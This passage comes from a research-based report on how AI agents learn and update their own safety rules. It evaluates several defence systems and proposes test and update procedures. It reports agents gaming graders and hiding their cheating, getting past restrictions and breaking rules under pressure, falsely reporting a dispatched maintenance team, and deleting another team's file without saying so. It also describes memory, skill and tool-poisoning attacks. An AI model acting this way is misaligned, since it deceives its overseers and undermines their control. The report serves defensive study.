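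The six models in Li and colleagues' study are also about a year old. Newer models may refuse more attacks on their own, which would leave fewer for the rules to prevent, or they may apply the rules better. The results support both possibilities. GPT-5.2 had the lowest attack success rate without rules, and its rate fell by the fewest percentage points when rules were added, while Claude used rules from every source very effectively.

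Recent models still need protection. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests six assistants, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, against attacks that adapt during a conversation. Its two defences lowered the attack success rate by only 8 to 9 percentage points on average, and about 30% of attacks still succeeded. Neither defence is ToolShield, so these results don't measure how well ToolShield would work.

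MT-AgentRisk's attacks don't adapt, because they follow a script written before the agent had any rules. The outside experts hadn't read the rules either. A real attacker can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or trying another tool. Dai and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on ReDiR, inserting up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one to distract the defence. The attack success rate stayed between 6.7% and 10% on 30 tasks. The same trick would be easy to try on ToolShield, where the agent has to attend to the rules along with everything else in a long conversation.

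### A minimum test plan

The published results are a poor forecast for a particular agent, since the effect of the rules ranged from 7 to 50 points depending on the model and how the researchers built the list. An owner can get a better estimate by testing the agent that will do the work, with its own tools. For the file tool, a reasonable minimum is 220 tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Example | What to count |
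|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks | 100 | Get the agent to blank the ledger over several messages | Harm done, whatever the agent says afterwards |
| Honest tasks with hidden hazards | 60 | Archive March's report where February's has the same name | Files lost and questions asked |
| Ordinary tasks | 60 | Move the meeting notes to an unused path | Tasks finished, refusals and questions asked |

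"Held-out" means the attacks played no part in writing or correcting the rules. Somebody who hasn't seen the agent's practice tests should write the attacks, as the four experts did. If the owner changes a rule after seeing an attack succeed, they can no longer use that attack to test the new list and need to replace it. It's also worth giving one of the writers the rule list, asking for ten attacks that get around it, and scoring those separately.

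The agent should attempt every task under three conditions: with no safety text, with a page of plain safety instructions, and with the learned rules. The plain instructions could tell it to check what an action will destroy or expose, to ask when a request is unclear, and to refuse harmful requests even if the user splits them up. They should contain nothing learned from testing the tool. Without this comparison, the owner can't tell whether the agent needed the rules or just a reminder to be careful. A reminder may help a lot, as the safety prompt did in the experiment by Tang and colleagues.

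The harness should restore the same starting files before each run and compare snapshots afterwards. If a language model judges outcomes that the snapshots don't show, a person should check a sample of the runs it labels as refusals as well as those it labels as completions, which would fill the gap in Li and colleagues' check.

Since every condition uses the same tasks, the owner can compare results task by task. Suppose 40 of the 100 attacks succeed with plain instructions and 25 with the rules. If the owner treats these results as two separate samples, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. If the owner compares them task by task and finds that 20 attacks succeeded only with the plain instructions and 5 only with the rules, the margin is about 9 points. The task-by-task comparison therefore gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs.

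Three runs of each task will show how much the results vary by chance. They don't count as three times as many tasks, because an agent that misses a hazard once will often miss it again. The owner should also have the agent explore the tool a second time from scratch and test the new list of rules on the same attacks. At Claude's rates, exploring the file tool again would cost roughly $9. If the two lists perform very differently, a single good score may have been luck.

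The plan is to run each of 220 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for 1,980 runs in total. At 31 cents per run, the average for ToolShield's practice tests, that would cost about $610, not counting the work of writing the tasks. On a smaller budget, it would be better to repeat each task fewer times than to drop a condition. Running each task once per condition would cost about $205.

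The owner should keep the learned rules only if they prevent more harm than the plain instructions without noticeably reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent finishes. If the two do equally well, the plain instructions are better because they take up less of the prompt and don't go out of date when the tool changes.

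## Updating the rules without making them worse

ToolShield's rule list stays fixed once real work begins, so each rule describes the tool as it was when tested. Suppose a new release of the invented file tool makes `move_file` return an error when the destination already holds a file, unless the call sets a new option, `replace`, to true. The repaired rule's opening statement, "`move_file` overwrites any file at the destination without warning", would then be false.

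Deleting the rule would be a mistake, because the hazard has moved into the new option. An agent that gets the error while archiving March's report may try again with `replace` switched on, and February's report will disappear as before. Leaving the rule alone causes a different problem. The 30 nightly exports each month start to fail, because nothing in the list tells the agent that it now needs the option. A better version would be:

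> `move_file` fails if the destination holds a file, unless `replace` is true. Ask the user before setting `replace` to true. In `exports/nightly`, set it without asking.

The part of the old rule about `write_file` stays the same. The guard also needs an update, but a guard that checks only the `replace` option would be dangerous on any computer still running the old release, where a plain move overwrites files. Every rule about a tool should therefore name the release it describes.

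### When the list has to change

A tool update is usually the easiest trigger to detect. Here the new option changes the schema of `move_file`, so the stored fingerprint no longer matches.

A new tool can make an old rule unsafe even if nothing else changes. Suppose the company connects an email tool that sends the contents of `exports/nightly` to customers every morning. Replacing a file there without asking was a small risk when only staff read the exports, but now a blank file would reach every customer. The agent should therefore test the new tool together with the old ones. If an agent with 40 functions gains five more, it has 420 new ordered pairs to consider, compared with the 1,560 it already had.

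Incidents are the third trigger for an update. A lost file suggests that a rule is missing, and repeated complaints about the agent's questions suggest that one is too broad. A single incident rarely shows how general the new rule should be, so the tester should recreate it in the sandbox and vary the details before anyone edits the list.

Most finished tasks justify no change. Cheng and colleagues instruct SafeCoEvo's updating agent to prefer making no change, then adding a short lesson to memory. Editing the general prompt is near the end of the list. The agent can add a new written procedure only after the same failure has occurred in at least three separate tasks.

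### How a list drifts

A list of rules can gradually get worse even though each update looks reasonable. For example, a user lets the agent replace an old draft, and the agent records that replacing drafts is fine. The user later gives similar approvals for the reports folder, then the archive. By the end of the year, the agent replaces almost anything without asking, although nobody decided that it should.

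In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues trace this kind of drift to how updates are selected. If an update worked once, that is evidence that it's useful, but not permission to apply it more widely. They argue that a stored statement should keep its original status, such as a tentative remark, something that applied to one conversation, or a standing instruction. The agent would then still treat "Yes, replace it" as an answer about one draft.

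The timing of feedback makes this drift more likely. A user notices a needless question immediately, but may not notice that February's report is gone until an auditor asks for it. An agent that learns from complaints will therefore get much more evidence of excessive caution than of lost files.

### Harmless experience can make an agent less safe

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents learn only from harmless tasks. It uses two existing memory systems, neither of which changes the underlying model. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of tasks and then stops learning. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons after each task, from failures as well as successes. At each step, the agent receives the three most relevant entries.

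The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. For the first memory system, web agents learned from 812 harmless tasks and then faced two sets of harmful ones. Agents in a simulated household learned from 269 harmless tasks and faced 269 dangerous ones. These are the average attack success rates across the seven models:

| Harmful tasks | Before learning | After learning |
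|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (100 browser tasks) | 47% | 59% |
| Agent-SafetyBench (657 web tasks) | 49% | 52% |
| SafeAgentBench (269 household tasks) | 22% | 30% |

The rate rose for every model on every set of tasks. Some of the increases, such as Claude's from 17% to 23% on BrowserART, are small enough to be chance, but chance doesn't explain why all 21 rates rose. With ReasoningBank, the rate rose early and didn't come back down. In one long run with Qwen3-32B, it went from about 52% to over 55% across more than 800 steps. Giving the agent more entries at a time also made it less safe.

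A longer prompt could have caused this by distracting the model, so the researchers replaced the entries with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, five models averaged 41% with no memory, 53% with the entries and 43% with the extra instructions. Most of the rise therefore came from the content of the entries.

That content was mostly ordinary advice about completing tasks. In one case, the agent had to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its memory contained tips on activating key components and breaking a task into steps, and the agent planned exactly what the user had asked for. Reviewers found that most changes from safe to unsafe behaviour came from entries like these. In other cases, the memory had only fixed formatting mistakes that used to stop the agent from finishing. These cases were 39% of Claude's changes on household tasks, so part of the measured rise reflects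 greater skill rather than less caution.

The researchers then mixed in 50 harmful tasks and controlled what the agents' memory kept from those tasks. Keeping only successful attempts at harmful tasks made the agents even less safe. Keeping refusals prevented much of the decline in safety, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues show these results as graphs without exact figures, so it's hard to say how much usefulness the agents lost for each gain in safety.

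ToolShield's rules are nearly all refusals, so they are more likely to make an agent too cautious than too willing. But many agents also keep a separate memory of how to do their work, and that memory could weaken the rules' effect. The owner should repeat the safety tests as the memory grows, even if nobody has edited a rule.

### Skills that carry harm into later work

Agents can also store whole procedures, usually called skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. This hook sends private configuration files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard one. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the hook that sends out the files.

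To measure how often this happens, the researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternates between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones, then ends with three harmless tasks in a new session where only the saved skills remain. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all using the same model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

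When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with the finding that harmless experience reduces safety, because Zhao and colleagues tested agents on harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues ended their sequences with harmless ones.

This matters for ToolShield because its practice tests are harmful requests that the agent often completes. If the same agent automatically saves successful procedures, it could save a working method for blanking the ledger. The harness should keep the sandbox's run records out of any memory where the agent stores task procedures.

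Mao and colleagues also built a defence, SafeEvolve. One model scores the risk of each new skill using the skill's history, and another can delete or narrow unsafe steps but can't add text. If harm occurs during a task, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent retrieved, and it retires skills with too many such marks. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also replays harmless tasks to check that a repaired skill still works, and quarantines doubtful skills before retiring them. The researchers tested both on one agent with two learning methods, for 150 new-session tasks per defence:

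| Defence | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm done | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |

SecureClaw is an existing tool that audits the agent's set-up and tightens it with fixed rules. It prevented about as much harm as either version of SafeEvolve, and the agent completed more tasks with it. But the unsafe skills that cause the harm remained in the library, and the agent still retrieved them often.

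Retiring skills also reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. When the researchers switched retirement off, the agent completed 60.7% of these tasks instead of 40.7%, while harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, a difference of two runs. Blaming every retrieved skill for a bad outcome probably retires many good ones too.

### SHE: small edits that have to earn their place

SHE, the system by Qu and colleagues, updates its rules in rounds. In each round, the agent attempts 15 tasks under normal conditions and under five kinds of attack, twice each, for a total of 180 runs. A second model then handles the failures:

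1. **Diagnose.** The model labels each failure with the kind of harm, the channel through which the risk arrived, and what the agent did wrong. Needless refusals count as failures too.
2. **Route.** It decides which of the four parts was responsible: the system prompt, the rule bank, the safety memory or the tool policy. A lesson goes into the memory only if the problem has survived two rounds or come back after a fix.
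3. **Edit.** It proposes a limited change to that part and names the runs that support it.
4. **Check validity.** It rejects edits that break the required format, remove abilities without good reason or exploit the grader.
5. **Select.** The agent attempts the tasks with the edited harness. SHE keeps the edit only if safety improves and usefulness doesn't fall. Otherwise it restores the previous version and records why the edit failed, so that later rounds can avoid the same mistake.

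SHE accepted only five updates in 20 rounds, four of them in the first six. The researchers then tested the result on 185 other tasks from the same benchmark and on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests that SHE had not learned from.

| Measure | No defence | Starting harness | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 34.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe behaviour without an attack | 42.9% | 25.7% | 19.8% |
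| Legitimate tasks completed under attack | 38.7% | 33.5% | 47.6% |
| AgentHarm: harm score | 51.9% | 19.8% | 9.8% |
| AgentHarm: harmful requests refused | 33.5% | 78.4% | 86.4% |

The attack success rate fell by 29.1 points, and 26.0 of those came from the starting harness, which contained a general prompt, a few rules, one memory entry and a basic tool policy. Learning accounts for the other 3.1, with a margin of error of at least 2 points. Learning made a bigger difference on AgentHarm, where it halved the harm score obtained with the starting harness alone.

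Learning contributed more to usefulness. The starting harness lowered the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack by about 5 percentage points, and the five updates raised it by 14. An owner with little time should therefore start with a sensible general policy, then use updates mainly to correct rules that block legitimate tasks.

GPT-5.5 wrote the edits in the main experiment and also judged the results on the first benchmark. When DeepSeek-V3.2, the model that ran the agent, wrote the edits instead, the attack success rate was 4.3% and the agent completed 40.4% of legitimate tasks under attack. An agent's own model can apparently write updates that protect as well as GPT-5.5's, although the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks with them.

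### SafeCoEvo: learning at two speeds

SafeCoEvo's faster process edits the written parts of the harness after each task. The slower one retrains the guard on its accumulated decisions, penalizing missed dangers more than false alarms.

In one published example, a user reported power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city. The agent noticed that it didn't know which electricity grid this meant, but picked one anyway and tried to restore power there. It then reported that it had sent a maintenance team, although its final check showed that no team was on the way. SafeCoEvo concluded from this run that the agent should resolve ambiguities before changing critical infrastructure and should report what its checks show. Both lessons would suit the file tool, and they concern the kind of honest mistake that ToolShield's tests mostly miss.

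Cheng and colleagues tested SafeCoEvo on a stream of 1,024 tasks, retraining the guard once, after the first 512:

| System | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed rules and guard | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Evolving rules, fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Evolving rules, retrained guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

As with SHE, the fixed starting point provided most of the safety, and learning greatly increased the number of tasks completed. A version of SHE that updated after every task had 24.1% unsafe outcomes on the same stream.

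The full system helped much more on tasks in which an attacker had added a malicious tool. On those 620 tasks, it reduced unsafe outcomes from 25.2% with fixed rules to 5.7%. On the other 404, which covered more general risks, it reduced them only from 33.4% to 26.9%.

The contrast was sharper on tasks that weren't used for learning. With evolving rules, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to zero on 200 attacks, but rose from 17% to 23% on 100 general safety tasks. Agents also completed 67% of the general tasks, down from 73%. The differences on general tasks are small enough to be chance, but they provide no evidence that the learned rules help with new accidents. Retraining the guard on the full stream brought unsafe outcomes on these tasks back to 17%, the same as with fixed rules.

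### Learning without a benchmark's verdict

Both systems depend on a benchmark's verdict on whether each run was safe, which live work seldom provides. SafeCoEvo's updating agent is instructed not to add memory entries when that verdict is missing.

If the old `move_file` overwrote February's report in an office and returned success, and nobody commented, an agent following SafeCoEvo's instructions would learn nothing from it. That is better than learning that the move went well, but the gap in the rules would remain.

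Some evidence is available outside a benchmark. Snapshots can show that a file's contents have vanished, a request to restore a backup suggests that somebody lost something, and users sometimes explain why they rejected an action. This evidence doesn't settle what the rule should be, so the safest approach is to use it to choose new sandbox tests. The rule can then be based on the test results, because in a sandbox the harness can compare the outcome with a known starting state.

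### Repairing a bad rule and everything derived from it

Chen and colleagues distinguish between blocking a harmful event, repairing the stored item that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that item. A guard can block a harmful action but leave the rule that led to it in the list, where it can affect the next task. They found little evidence in the research they reviewed on repairing derived items, or on what happens when an agent resumes learning afterwards.

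Suppose that, before the new release, an agent learned from an inaccurate mock that `move_file` fails when the destination exists. It removed the check from its guard and wrote a similar rule for moving folders. Another department copied the list. Deleting the original rule leaves three other places where files can disappear. To find them, the owner needs a record for each rule. For the rule about the new release, it might look like this:

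| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Rule | Ask before setting `replace` to true outside `exports/nightly`, version 3 |
| Tool release | 2.0 |
| Source | Run records of two dummy-file tests, and the loss of February's report |
| Replaces | Version 2, written for release 1.4 |
| Derived items | The guard for `move_file`, and a copy in the finance agent's list |
| Retest | At the next release, or after 90 days |
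| Approved by | The person responsible for the archive |

Recording each rule's source lets a reviewer check whether the evidence supports the rule. If a mock turns out to be unreliable, the owner can also find every rule based on it, including any that an attacker planted through it.

Old versions are worth keeping so that an update can be undone, because the newest version isn't always the best. When Cheng and colleagues retrained SafeCoEvo's guard, its results on separate tasks peaked after the 13th pass through the data and then got worse, even though the training loss stayed low.

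The owner has to roll back rules and tools together. If the company returns to the old file tool but keeps the new rules, the agent will assume that a plain move can't overwrite anything. Using the old rules with the new tool mostly causes needless questions and failed exports.

Expiry dates catch changes that nobody noticed, but deleting a rule when it expires could remove protection that the agent still needs. A restriction's expiry date should trigger a retest, and the restriction should stay in force until somebody has reviewed the result. An exemption can safely lapse, because the agent then goes back to asking. The exemption for `exports/nightly` might last 90 days, after which someone confirms that nobody needs the old exports.

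After removing a bad rule, the owner has to deal with its copies and anything derived from it. Text and code are easy to delete or rewrite. If someone has trained a guard model on the bad rule's verdicts, the only dependable fix is to go back to a version from before that training and retrain it without those verdicts. The owner must also delete the misleading run records, or the agent may learn the same rule again.

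A week without problems is weak evidence that a bad rule has been removed, because a leftover rule has no effect until the agent gets a matching task. The tester should run a task that would have triggered the bad rule, let the agent resume learning, and run the task again.

### An update procedure

Comparing each new list only with the previous one can hide drift. With 100 test attacks, an update that lets two more succeed is well within the margin of error, so it would probably pass. After ten such updates, 20 more attacks would succeed. The tester should therefore also compare the new list with the first one the owner approved. These steps put that comparison together with the other precautions:

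1. **Contain the problem.** If the tool has changed or somebody has lost data, make the agent ask before every call to the affected function until the update is ready.
2. **Reproduce it in the sandbox.** Use the release of the tool that the agent will use at work. Pair each harmful test with a similar task in which the same action is correct.
3. **Make the smallest edit that fixes it.** Correct or narrow an existing rule before adding another. A person should approve every new exemption and every change that removes a restriction.
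4. **Check the edited rule.** Repeat the tests of its factual claims, review any guard code, and look for conflicts with the rest of the list.
5. **Compare three lists.** Run the same attacks, honest tasks with hidden hazards and ordinary tasks with the new list, the previous one and the first approved one. Running the 220-task plan once for each list would cost about $205. For a minor correction, 20 closely related tasks with the new and previous lists would cost about $12, and the full comparison can wait for a quarterly review.
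6. **Release it gradually.** Start with one agent or folder, and keep the previous list available together with the tool release it describes.
7. **Update everything derived from the old rule.** This includes guards, copies in other agents' lists and rules written by analogy. Run at least one test on each.
8. **Replace the tests that shaped the edit.** Add them to a set that the harness repeats after every update, and have someone write new attacks for the next comparison.

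## How self-written rules can be gamed

Bad rules can come from flawed incentives or deliberate tampering, as well as from the accidental mistakes that the checks and updates described so far address. An automatic score may reward a rule that satisfies the grader without preventing harm. An agent that learns from finished tasks may record ways around its own safeguards. An outsider may plant material that later becomes a rule. Researchers have shown that agents exploit graders, look for ways around blocks and act on planted material. There is much less evidence that these exploits, workarounds or planted material end up in an agent's rules.

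### Rules that raise the score

Suppose a harness tests rules for the invented file tool and keeps the ones that improve a score. If the score counts only lost files, the rule "refuse every move" gets a perfect score. If a language model judges the agent's final message, "say that you checked the destination" could raise the score without preventing any losses. If every harmful test involves `ledger.xlsx`, "never touch `ledger.xlsx`" would pass them all but leave the payroll unprotected.

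A result from Cheng and colleagues shows that a safety score can be misleading if it ignores whether the agent completes its tasks. On the 620 tasks with a malicious tool, adding a ready-made guard cut unsafe outcomes from 95% to 31%, but the agent then completed about one task in 600. It had completed only 2% without the guard, so the attacks caused most of its loss of usefulness.

SHE keeps an edit only if usefulness doesn't fall, so it rejects blanket refusal. Before scoring an edit, it runs a validity check meant to catch subtler tricks. The check rejects edits that exploit the grader, add restrictions the run records don't support, or make the agent look safer without changing much. It also helps that the judge is told to count an action, such as sending an email, as completed only if the tool results confirm it.

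Qu and colleagues never tested the harness with only the validity check removed, and they don't report how many edits the check rejected for exploiting the grader. GPT-5.5 both wrote the edits and judged the main results, so an edit could have succeeded by matching GPT-5.5's biases as a judge. Two results suggest this wasn't the main reason for the gains. Learning still halved the harm score on the AgentHarm tests, which GPT-4o judged. And with GPT-5.5 still judging, even fewer attacks succeeded when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the edits than when GPT-5.5 did.

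SafeCoEvo has two other countermeasures. One is a penalty for over-blocking. During retraining, the guard gains half a point for passing a safe action and loses half a point for flagging one. On two outside benchmarks, the retrained guard caught slightly more unsafe cases but also flagged slightly more safe ones. On one of them, it recognised 88.4% of safe cases, down from 89.6%. The penalty therefore didn't prevent all over-blocking, and there is no comparison without it to show how much it helped.

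The other countermeasure removes clues about the benchmark. The updating agent isn't given the benchmark's name, and its instructions forbid it to put benchmark names, task numbers, exact attack text or exact tool names into a lesson. But when the judge's reasoning is available, the agent receives it and is told to base its diagnosis on it, which could teach the agent what the judge looks for. Tasks from the same benchmark also resemble each other, even with the names removed.

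SafeCoEvo's results on other benchmarks suggest that much of what it learned was specific to one style of attack. On new scenarios from the benchmark that supplied its practice attacks, evolving rules raised the share of tasks completed from 2% to 86.5%. On AgentHarm, they raised accuracy only from 45.3% to 46.7%. On AgentDojo, the fixed rules had already reduced unsafe outcomes to zero, so evolving rules could not improve safety further. The comparison is rough because the AgentHarm and AgentDojo tests used only tasks that a DeepSeek model had failed. Learning one style of attack isn't cheating, but an owner who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate how much evolving rules help on other benchmarks.

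The ban on tool names also kept SafeCoEvo's agent from storing a rule such as "`move_file` overwrites any file at the destination" in that form. An owner who wants rules for one tool should allow its name and remove only details that come from the tests, such as the names of dummy files.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test either countermeasure separately. The automatic check on each proposed update examines only its structure, so a well-formatted lesson that exploits the grader would pass.

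### Lessons that teach evasion

Suppose `move_file` times out while the agent is archiving a report. The agent finishes the job by reading the report and saving a copy in the archive with `write_file`. The next day, a guard blocks a move because February's report is already at the destination. The agent uses `write_file` again, this time with the option to replace existing contents, and overwrites February's report.

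Both run records show a failed move, a successful write and a finished task. A system that learns from finished tasks could learn the same rule from each: "If `move_file` fails, use `write_file`." The rule is useful if the move timed out, but dangerous if a safety block stopped it.

SafeCoEvo's instructions forbid lessons on avoiding, disabling or hiding from a safeguard. After a safeguard blocks an action, a lesson can recommend asking for authorisation, taking a read-only step or finishing the parts of the job that the block doesn't affect. After a timeout or a malformed input, it can recommend another method. If later feedback shows that the block was a mistake, the lesson can describe when the action is acceptable, but not how to get past the safeguard.

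Any owner could copy this ban, but it has the same weaknesses as any other prompt instruction, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure its effect. The updating agent also has to know why a call failed. "Permission denied" could come from a safety check or an expired password, so the harness should label each failure in the run record as a safety block or an ordinary error.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested written bans on cheating in a related setting. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the prompts increased cheating in four models. Cheating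 also shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. A ban on teaching evasion could likewise prevent most bad lessons but leave a few that are harder to recognise.

Agents also look for ways around blocks even when no lesson has encouraged them to. A practitioner interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, described one that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got past a restriction on broadcasting messages. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents tried other commands when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) found that agents broke safety rules when they couldn't finish a task within them. Models with stronger reasoning did so sooner because they built arguments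 to justify the violation. If an agent later writes a rule based on such a run, it could give that justification as the reason for the rule.

ToolShield's agent summarises its own runs, so if it cheats, its summary may omit the cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Rules should therefore be based on the logged calls and the final state of the files.

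### How much models differ

Some models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of software files. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

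| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last three models all come from Google, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. The figures measure cheating on tasks, which may not predict how well a model writes rules. The tracker is more useful for deciding how closely to watch the agent during practice runs, because a model that cheats in most runs will leave many misleading records.

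### Whether models go easy on themselves

No published study appears to test directly whether a model writes more lenient rules for itself than for another agent. The little indirect evidence available suggests that models don't. In SHE's main experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote rules for an agent that ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and the agent behaved unsafely in 19.8% of the tasks that involved no attack. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the rules instead, that figure was 17.6%. But SHE discards any edit that doesn't improve safety, so it would rarely have kept lenient rules. ToolShield has no such filter, and the published rules that Claude wrote are still nearly all refusals, although Claude was responding to a prompt about recognising harm.

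To test directly whether a model writes different rules for itself than for others, a researcher could give it the same run records twice, saying once that the rules will apply to the model itself and once that they will apply to a different agent. Another agent could then follow each list of rules on the same set of tasks. The researcher would need to repeat this many times, because two lists written from the same records will differ somewhat by chance.

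### False documentation and planted memories

ToolShield's agent builds its tests from the tool's documentation, so a false description can hide a hazard. If the documentation for `share_link` included the false claim that only the file's owner could open the link, the agent might decide that the function exposes nothing and skip it. Extra tests of the other functions wouldn't reveal the hazard. A false warning that a competitor's file tool corrupts data might also lead the agent to write a harmful rule against using that tool.

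Li and colleagues tested neither possibility, so this is an argument about ToolShield rather than a finding. Calling every function directly, whatever its description says, would expose many false claims, but not a tool that behaves well only during testing.

Qu and colleagues did measure what happens when attackers plant material in an agent's memory or tamper with its tools. They ran 185 tasks under five kinds of attack, and these were the attack success rates:

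| Attack | No defence | Starting harness | After learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted memory | 47.5% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Tampered tools | 38.1% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Several channels at once | 31.7% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Planted context | 28.3% | 7.6% | 6.0% |
| Instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 27.1% | 10.3% | 6.0% |

Planted memory was the most effective attack on an undefended agent. The starting harness stopped most of these attacks, and the further gain from learning was small enough that it could be due to chance. SHE's system prompt includes an instruction to treat memory and tool results as information, not as commands that outrank the user's. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision. An agent can keep a supplier's note about `move_file` without treating it as a rule.

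These tests measure whether planted material misleads the agent during a task, not how often a learning system turns that material into a permanent rule. Mao and colleagues' experiments come closer. Their agents saved harmful procedures and reused them in a later session, but these were task skills, not safety rules.

### Bad examples in shared records

Agents often learn from shared records, so one bad example can affect them all. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6-luna. Agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier work.

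When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a cheat that the system had accepted. Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still copied it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. In another, adding a line about an audit that had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

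This is a good reason not to leave a withdrawn rule in the agent's prompt with a note that it no longer applies. The owner can keep the old version in an archive that the agent doesn't read, so the agent can't copy it. Vaid didn't test whether removing a rejected cheat stops others from copying it.

Vaid's results are more encouraging about written lessons. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Condensing a run into notes seems to remove much of its influence, so a cheating run may do more damage as an example in the agent's context than as the source of a short rule, although Vaid's notes weren't safety rules.

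The model matters here too. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

### Rule packages from strangers and users who know the rules

ToolShield's software includes ready-made rule lists, and Li and colleagues found that rules from one model can protect another. That makes sharing rules attractive, but a package from a stranger could contain fifty sound rules and one harmful exemption, such as permission to overwrite anything in the backup folder. A restriction that sounds prudent can also do damage. For example, "Refuse to copy financial records" would stop the agent from backing up the ledger.

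There is no evidence yet on how often this happens or how well agents resist it. The safest way to use such a package is as a list of ideas for tests. The owner can then keep the rules that the tests support and write any exemptions themselves.

Users can also learn the rules, from a published list or by noticing which requests the agent refuses, and then avoid triggering them. Somebody who has read ToolShield's rules may therefore succeed against it more often than the outside experts, whose success rate was 18%.

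An attacker can also succeed by trying many times. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models, and 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant, GPT-6.1 Terra. If attempts were independent, someone who made 200 of them would have a 45% chance of at least one success. The harness should therefore count blocked requests and alert a person after the first few. Hard checks on what a call would do are also better than rules that work only while they stay secret, because knowing that the file server refuses to replace the ledger doesn't help anyone replace it.

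### Separating the writer from the approver

In ToolShield, the agent that writes a rule also puts it into effect. Lee and Lee (2026) argue in *Subjects, Not Authors* that an agent should never have that power over rules that bind it. Their design is for dataspaces, where companies share data under contracts that software enforces. An agent can draft a policy, but a person has to approve it. The approval covers only that exact draft, works once and soon expires, so nobody can change the text afterwards.

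The researchers also tested how easily a harmful edit could get past an automatic filter that decides which drafts need closer review. They made 90 small edits to a policy and checked the effect of each on 344,512 requests. Seventy-five of the edits changed what the policy allowed or required. Six of those 75 left the policy's text alone and changed only how sensitive a piece of data was supposed to be. The filter compared the old and new text, so it missed all six. Of the other 69, it missed 33 when the researchers applied its conditions narrowly and none when they applied them broadly.

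The file tool has the same weakness. Suppose a rule forbids public links to payroll files, and a separate list defines which files those are. Removing `salaries.xlsx` from the list lets the agent publish the file, even though the rule's wording hasn't changed. The approver should therefore review changes to definitions, folder lists and the small programs that check conditions as carefully as changes to the rules.

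Lee and Lee warn that approval becomes a formality when people have too many drafts to review. They estimate that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participants. They suggest capping the number of risky changes each person can approve and publishing the length of the queue. An owner with one agent could limit it to proposing a few rules a week.

### Evidence, fixed limits and hidden tests

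If each rule's record lists its supporting runs, as in SHE and SafeCoEvo, the approver can easily reject a rule with no supporting runs. But a real run can contain planted text, so the record should also show where each piece of information came from, even after the agent has copied or summarised it. Tracking the origin of content prevented 22 failures in the experiments in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* that a guard checking only the immediate action let through.

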